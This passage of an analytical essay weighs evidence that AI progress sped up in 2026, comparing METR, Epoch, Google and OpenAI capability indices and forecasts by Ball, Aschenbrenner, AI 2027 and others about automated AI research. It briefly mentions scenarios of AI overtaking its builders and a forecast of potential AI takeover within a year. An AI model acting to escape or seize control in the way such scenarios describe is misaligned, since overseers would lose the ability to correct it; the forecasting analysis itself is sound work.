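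The next two results were above the trend. Epoch AI reported on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set. That is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Because two labs reached the same level within weeks, the rise is less likely to be a fluke of one model, but it is too early to infer a new trend from models released in a single month.

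Google's own index, published in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), shows less sign of a change. It has reportedly been close to linear for two years, with Argon above the line, and Google reportedly did not credit automation for this. Argon's score may be the start of a steeper trend or just the result of one good model, and the scores of Google's next few models will be better evidence of which it is.

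OpenAI also has its own version, the OpenAI ECI. Its November report listed the index as a research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. Those two can rise quickly without the models improving faster, so the index is the most relevant of the three to Ball's prediction. On the public Epoch index, progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady rate. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it believed agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures on agent use because AI research had many potential bottlenecks.

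### Why the indices disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each index includes. Epoch AI's trend follows the best public model from any company, so one lab can speed up without changing the trend until it overtakes the leader. nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and put it in the lead, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, until it caught up and began to set records. On this account, each lab roughly doubled its pace once, at different times, so the frontier did not double its pace twice.

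The baseline's starting date can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. METR's baseline for Anthropic ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose a lab's scores rose by 7 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 a year since. Over the baseline period, the lab would have had six slow months and thirteen fast ones, averaging 11.8 points a year. Its 2026 pace would be 1.2 times the baseline, even though it had not changed since September 2024. If METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers is inflated by the same proportion, the real pace in 2026 is only about 1.2 times that of 2025.

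The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast an index rises. An index that relies heavily on programming tests will rise faster if labs are concentrating on programming. A lab that chooses its own benchmarks may also unintentionally tune its models to them, because its researchers look at those scores every day. dprkay suggested that indices may tend towards straight lines because people build new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, which could hide an acceleration. AECI, Google's index and Epoch AI's index also use different units, so a rise of 29 points on one and 14 on another is little evidence of which company is improving faster.

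Training compute makes it even harder to compare labs. METR was able to examine how Anthropic's training compute grew, but nobody has published a similar check for Google or OpenAI. Even if their trend lines clearly bent upward, it would be unclear whether better methods or larger data centers were the cause.

### From 1.9 to fourteenfold

Ball started from efficiency gains of fourfold a year. At 1.9 times that rate, efficiency would rise about fourteenfold a year (4^1.9). This lies between his 800 percent case (1.5 times the old pace) and his 4,000 percent case (2.7 times). METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times covers Ball's cautious case of 480 percent and extends slightly beyond the case he considered unlikely.

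The fourteenfold figure assumes that all progress on the index comes from better algorithms. It is an upper estimate because if anything else raised the scores, algorithms contributed less. Anthropic may have tuned its models more closely to the benchmarks, or the baseline may have been unusually slow, as METR suggested. If training runs grew faster than before, that would also lower the estimate.

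But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which raises the figure. If total progress nearly doubled its pace while training compute grew no faster, efficiency had to more than double its pace. Cotra estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The last column of the table is corrected in the same way, with training compute growing fivefold a year throughout.

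| Acceleration factor | Where it comes from | Efficiency gain per year, if all progress is algorithmic | Efficiency gain per year, if training compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ball's starting point | 4× | 4× |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative estimates | 4.6× | 5.4× |
| 1.4 | All developers' models | 7× | 13× |
| 1.9 | Anthropic's models | 14× | 59× |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative estimates | 56× | About 1,200× |

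Whether fourteenfold is too high or too low therefore depends on why the scores rose. If METR's factor is accurate and training compute kept to its trend, fourteenfold is too low. But the conversion shouldn't be taken literally, because the bottom row implies that a lab's methods became over a thousand times as efficient in a year, which is very hard to believe. Either the highest estimates are wrong, or points on the index stopped corresponding closely to effective compute, perhaps because new training methods help most with the kinds of task in benchmarks. Ball's fourfold was also only a guess about the industry. Anthropic's efficiency gain was likely well above fourfold, but these data can't distinguish 10-fold from 50-fold.

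### Was Ball right about 2026?

Ball claimed that it would be wise to expect faster progress in 2026 than in any previous year. For Anthropic, this was very probably correct. Every analysis reported by METR gave a factor above 1, and most of the twelve months it covered fell in 2026. The baseline is an average, so one earlier year could have been faster than the baseline. The lowest estimate, 1.1, would leave little room for that, but the central estimate of 1.9 leaves plenty.

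But Ball's prediction was about AI as a whole, and the evidence for a broad acceleration is weaker. METR's 1.4 and the November records point to an acceleration. Epoch AI's steady trend up to September and Google's nearly straight line point to a year much like 2025, with some good models near the end. Overall, it is more likely than not that progress across the industry sped up modestly, perhaps by 20% to 40%. That would make Ball right, but by a small enough margin that a different choice of benchmarks could reverse the verdict.

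Ball also called this "probably the conservative forecast". People who study the question closely had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, who was surprised that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Ball's stronger claim was that automation would bring "at least a step-change improvement in AI progress". A doubling of the pace at one leading lab could reasonably count as a step change, but it would support his claim only if automation caused it.

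### Did agents cause the acceleration?

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is the best evidence in favor, because it comes from people who saw Anthropic's internal data. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Outsiders can still ask how much agents would have to raise researchers' productivity for the estimate to be true.

Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to estimate the required increase in labor. Algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the doubling came from AI. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the gain in labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimated a gain of roughly 10 times and noted that Anthropic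 staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

The same reasoning works forwards. The table starts from different estimates of how much AI multiplies each researcher's output, weights labor and experiments equally, and has training compute growing fivefold a year as before. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower the results.

| Output per researcher | Where it comes from | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
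|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Kwa's central estimate, from code written in spring 2026 | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 4× | Anthropic's staff poll | 2× | 1.5× |
| 10× | Cotra's estimate of what is needed | 3.2× | 2× |
| 12× | Informal reports from Anthropic staff | 3.5× | 2.1× |

Kwa's estimate can explain about a third of METR's acceleration, and the staff poll can explain about half. To explain nearly all of it, researchers would have to be around ten times as productive, and the only direct evidence for that figure is staff's own estimates of their productivity. Agents did improve between spring and October, but developers have badly misjudged their own speed before, and a jump from 2.5 to 10 times within a few months would be remarkable. This suggests that either productivity rose very quickly or agents caused much less than 80 percent of the acceleration.

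The timing also fits poorly with agents being the main cause. Anthropic's scores began rising faster in October 2025, when its engineers were merging only a few times as much code as before. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. If agents were the main cause throughout, the trend line for the scores should have kept getting steeper over those months. nostalgebraist saw a single bend with a roughly straight line on either side. As Cotra's argument implies, new ideas getting harder to find could cancel out the growing help from agents, but the two effects would have to balance almost exactly.

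nostalgebraist proposed a simpler cause, that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models that OpenAI had got in 2024. Hardly anyone credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic had released a model with a reasoning mode by February 2025, so the explanation has to be that it expanded this training later, and nobody outside the company can confirm that. It fits the start of the acceleration better than agents do. It is less convincing for late 2026, when METR thought AI was the main cause and had evidence that others lack.

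Some Anthropic researchers named other causes. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment brought up hiring, with one ranking it first among the causes and the other placing it in the top two. A third favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Steady staff growth was already part of the old trend, so hiring can speed up progress only if it outpaces earlier hiring. The redacted factor could be a new training method, better data or something else.

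Compute for experiments is a more serious rival explanation, because METR's statement about compute concerned training. Karthik Tadepalli made this argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to:

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they come up with far more experiments worth running, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them ten times the compute. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

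Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, without data on what the company did. Because chips were scarce, the real increase may have been much smaller. If Anthropic only doubled its research compute while labor rose tenfold, labor would account for about 80 percent of the combined gain.

The split also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more research compute because agents gave it more to test, then agents accounted for the whole 80 percent, since without them it would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra compute. But a government that wants to slow AI down might ask what would happen if it capped research compute without restricting agents. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, holding research compute to its old trend would have removed almost half of the gain.

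## How does the forecast compare with others?

Ball expected about as many AI workers at each lab as *AI 2027* did (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes the people who build it. Ball's number is hundreds of times smaller than the 100 million in Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", part of *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay also estimated how much faster algorithms would improve, with figures from 4 to 50 times, but Ball did not. Most forecasts made in 2026 instead address when AI research will no longer need people. Some forecasters expect this in 2027, and others doubt it will happen this decade.

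### A hundred million researchers

In June 2024, when a leading lab had a few hundred researchers and engineers, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner estimated that the AI chips available by 2027 could do the thinking of 100 million researchers working day and night. He expected there to be tens of millions of chips. An hour on one chip cost about $1, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes a trillion tokens an hour equal to the thinking of almost 170 million people. He rounded this to 200 million and set half the chips aside for experiments, leaving 100 million.

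The result depends heavily on how many tokens an hour count as one researcher. Peter Steinberger's 100 agents at OpenAI used about 8.4 million tokens an hour each, so by Aschenbrenner's measure they would count as 140,000 researchers. A trillion tokens an hour would run only about 120,000 agents like Steinberger's, which is close to Ball's number. The comparison is rough, because Steinberger's agents mostly reread text, which takes less computing power than writing it. But the two forecasts differ much less in computing power than in number of workers.

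Aschenbrenner also expected the copies to think fast. By his estimate, a lab could replace every 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as quickly. This would cut the lab's total thinking by four fifths, but work that has to be done in order would finish much sooner. He thought a lab could have about a million researchers, each running at roughly 100 times human speed.

Aschenbrenner expected a millionfold increase in research effort to make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast, because chips for experiments would still be scarce. This implies that the speed of progress grows with effort to the power of one sixth. If the same exponent held for smaller increases, growth from 5,000 workers to 100,000 would make progress 20^(1/6), or about 1.6, times as fast. That is close to Ball's 800 percent case, which works out at 1.5 times. Aschenbrenner called his tenfold estimate conservative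 and had in mind researchers far better than interns, so he might well expect more from Ball's workforce.

Aschenbrenner took seriously an objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier labs, and Bradbury thought this was because they lack chips. A lab that added agents without adding chips might also gain little. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the labs had learned in private. He added that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but did not seem to be pulling ahead. The first part of the reply is persuasive. The DeepMind example is weaker support, since it suggests that chips alone aren't enough but doesn't show that extra labor would be.

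Aschenbrenner also sketched a slower path, in which AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, then speeds up progress by at least 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before fits the start of that path. His forecast of the number of AI agents has been less accurate. He expected 100 million intern-level software engineers "in the next couple years", even before full AI researchers arrived, and no lab has reported anything near that many.

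### A workforce that hardly grows

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which has about 3,000 staff in early 2026. It measures the effect of AI as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 4, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in four weeks without AI, including the time that experiments take.

| Date in the scenario | Copies of the model | Thinking speed compared with people | Algorithmic progress |
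|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Not given | Not given | 3× |
| March 2027 | 200,000 | 30× | 4× |
| June 2027 | 250,000 | Not given | 10× |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | 50× | 50× |

From March to September 2027 the number of copies rises by only half, but the multiplier rises from 4 to 50, mostly because each copy becomes more capable. In March the copies are superhuman programmers, and people still choose most of the research. By September each copy is better at AI research than any person. If the scenario is right, the number of agents is therefore a very poor guide to the pace of progress.

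In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain also uses only 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its agent, and 25 percent for experiments. Removing the people would still slow research by half. Research is about ten times as fast as normal, but total progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it used to come from growth in compute, which the agents don't speed up.

### What Ball shares with them

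Ball's essay mentioned *AI 2027* as an example of the concern that automated research could change the nature of AI, and he shares several of its premises. Like Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*, Ball thought that AI could automate AI research before most other work, because researchers do their jobs on computers. He also expected the public to see little of this, as in the scenario, where OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research.

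*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. It describes a scenario in which AI does the work of 100 assistants for each of them, or up to a million assistants in total. Ball's forecast gives a similar total, since three labs with 200,000 workers each would have 600,000.

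| Forecast | AI workers | AI workers per person | By when | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | More than 100,000 | About 2028 | 10× |
| *AI 2027* | 200,000–300,000 at the leading company | 67–100 | March–September 2027 | 4–50× |
| Ball | Hundreds of thousands at each lab | About 20–40 | February 2028 at the latest | 1.1–2.7× in the cases he gave figures for |

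Ball's ratio assumes a lab with 5,000 staff and an AI workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. His number is as bold as the one in *AI 2027* in one respect, because he applied it to every frontier lab, whereas *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. He was far more cautious about the workforce's effect on progress. Even his 4,000 percent case, which he thought unlikely, is slower than OpenBrain's progress in March 2027. He gave no figures for his "flying car" scenario, in which AI itself makes the main advances, so his full range extends higher than the table suggests.

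Part of the gap comes from different views of how a lab makes decisions. *Situational Awareness* lists freedom from "politicking" among the advantages of automated researchers, while Ball expected people to keep arguing over scarce chips. In *AI 2027*, the agents begin advising on how to allocate resources in mid-2027 and gradually earn management's trust. That timeline seems too quick. An agent can build a track record on short-term decisions within months, but a lab may need a year or more to learn whether it chose the right line of research.

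### How the scenario's authors changed their dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other authors had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities.

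The authors have since revised their forecasts several times, using three milestones. An *automated coder* exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The third milestone is AI that is at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

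| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. The group published it after coding agents improved faster than it had expected. A week after Ball's essay, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. By August they put it at 70 to 90 percent.

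A calculation from that month shows that forecasts can differ by two years solely because of disagreement about how much AI speeds up coding today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that AI multiplies coding speed by a factor whose excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current factor was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and ends in May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the current factor could be as low as 1.04. Starting from an excess of 0.04, the rise to 19 takes almost 45 months and ends in spring 2030.

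METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Several simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's result, gave a median of February 2027. Before the adjustment, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. That mismatch is a reason both to revise the model and to suspect that METR's estimate was too high. Several of the methods start from the same evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent methods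 would be.

### Is AI progress ahead of the scenario?

Lifland and colleagues took METR's factor of 1.9, attributed 80 percent of the increase to AI, and got an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the scenario's own multipliers suggest a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that level around January 2027, two or three months after METR's data end.

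The lead also depends on AI having caused 80 percent of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure. If AI caused half, roughly the share that the poll of Anthropic's staff can explain, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.45 overall and 1.9 for algorithms, and Anthropic would be about level with the scenario. If AI caused only a third, as Kwa's productivity estimate implies, the figures would be 1.3 and 1.6, and Anthropic would be at a stage that OpenBrain reached in the first half of 2026.

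The labs are probably behind *AI 2027* on the number of agents. A lab with 2,000 research staff and OpenAI's October rate of agent use would have had about 3,800 agents running at an average moment. If that number kept doubling every 2.3 months, it would reach 200,000 in mid-November 2027, eight months later than in *AI 2027* but still within Ball's window. The comparison mixes two companies, since METR studied Anthropic and the growth rate comes from OpenAI. But if the estimates are even roughly right, either a substantial speed-up arrived with far fewer agents than *AI 2027* projected, or agents were not its main cause.

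### When will AI research no longer need people?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warned that people who argue about AI timelines are often talking about different events. He distinguished between the date when an AI system gains some ability, the date when AI has taken over research in practice, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. For example, he reported that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about control and gives little indication of how many agents a lab will run. The post also covered a later piece by Ball on what to call recursive self-improvement and how to approach it.

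In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, though he thought a demonstration with a non-frontier model might come within a year or two. Clark's deadline is almost 11 months after Ball's window closes. His forecast also requires a more capable AI than Ball's does, but sets no minimum number of systems, so a single one could meet it.

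Clark based his estimate on public evidence, much of it from benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Agents did less well at turning raw models into useful assistants. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for human teams. All of these tasks have a score that an agent can try to raise, so they are better evidence of how well agents do engineering than of how well they choose what to study.

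Clark acknowledged that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, though he thought it could already automate vast amounts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Like Ball, he argued that AI may not need to invent such ideas, because the field mostly advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it. The argument supports continued progress better than it supports a 2028 date for removing people entirely, because if even one project in fifty needs an unusual idea, a lab will still want somebody who can supply it.

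Forecasts for earlier dates had much lower odds at the start of the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In August, Anthropic's index still showed no fully autonomous work at the company, so full automation by the end of the year looks extremely unlikely.

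After METR's assessment, several people moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Mowshowitz quoted Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. The trend is a shaky basis for a date because it could stall once only the hardest tasks remain. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

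The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the larger changes to his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress partly answers Clark's doubt about original ideas, although proofs are easier to check than new training methods.

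Patel's estimate for AI researchers is close to OpenAI's goal of a true automated researcher by March 2028. Both are about the quality of the best AI system, while Ball's forecast is about the number of agents, so his could come true without theirs and vice versa.

Ege Erdil, who in 2025 had thought AI very far from doing simple software engineering by itself, still expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate of November 27, 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Clark's 60 percent and Erdil's 20 percent are for different outcomes, since an AI system could be able to build its successor without making progress explosive. Naam was sceptical that this ability would lead to explosive progress, and CSET's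 experts could not agree on whether it would. Somebody who thinks scarce chips will hold back automated researchers could accept both numbers and still expect every frontier lab to have hundreds of thousands of agents by February 2028.
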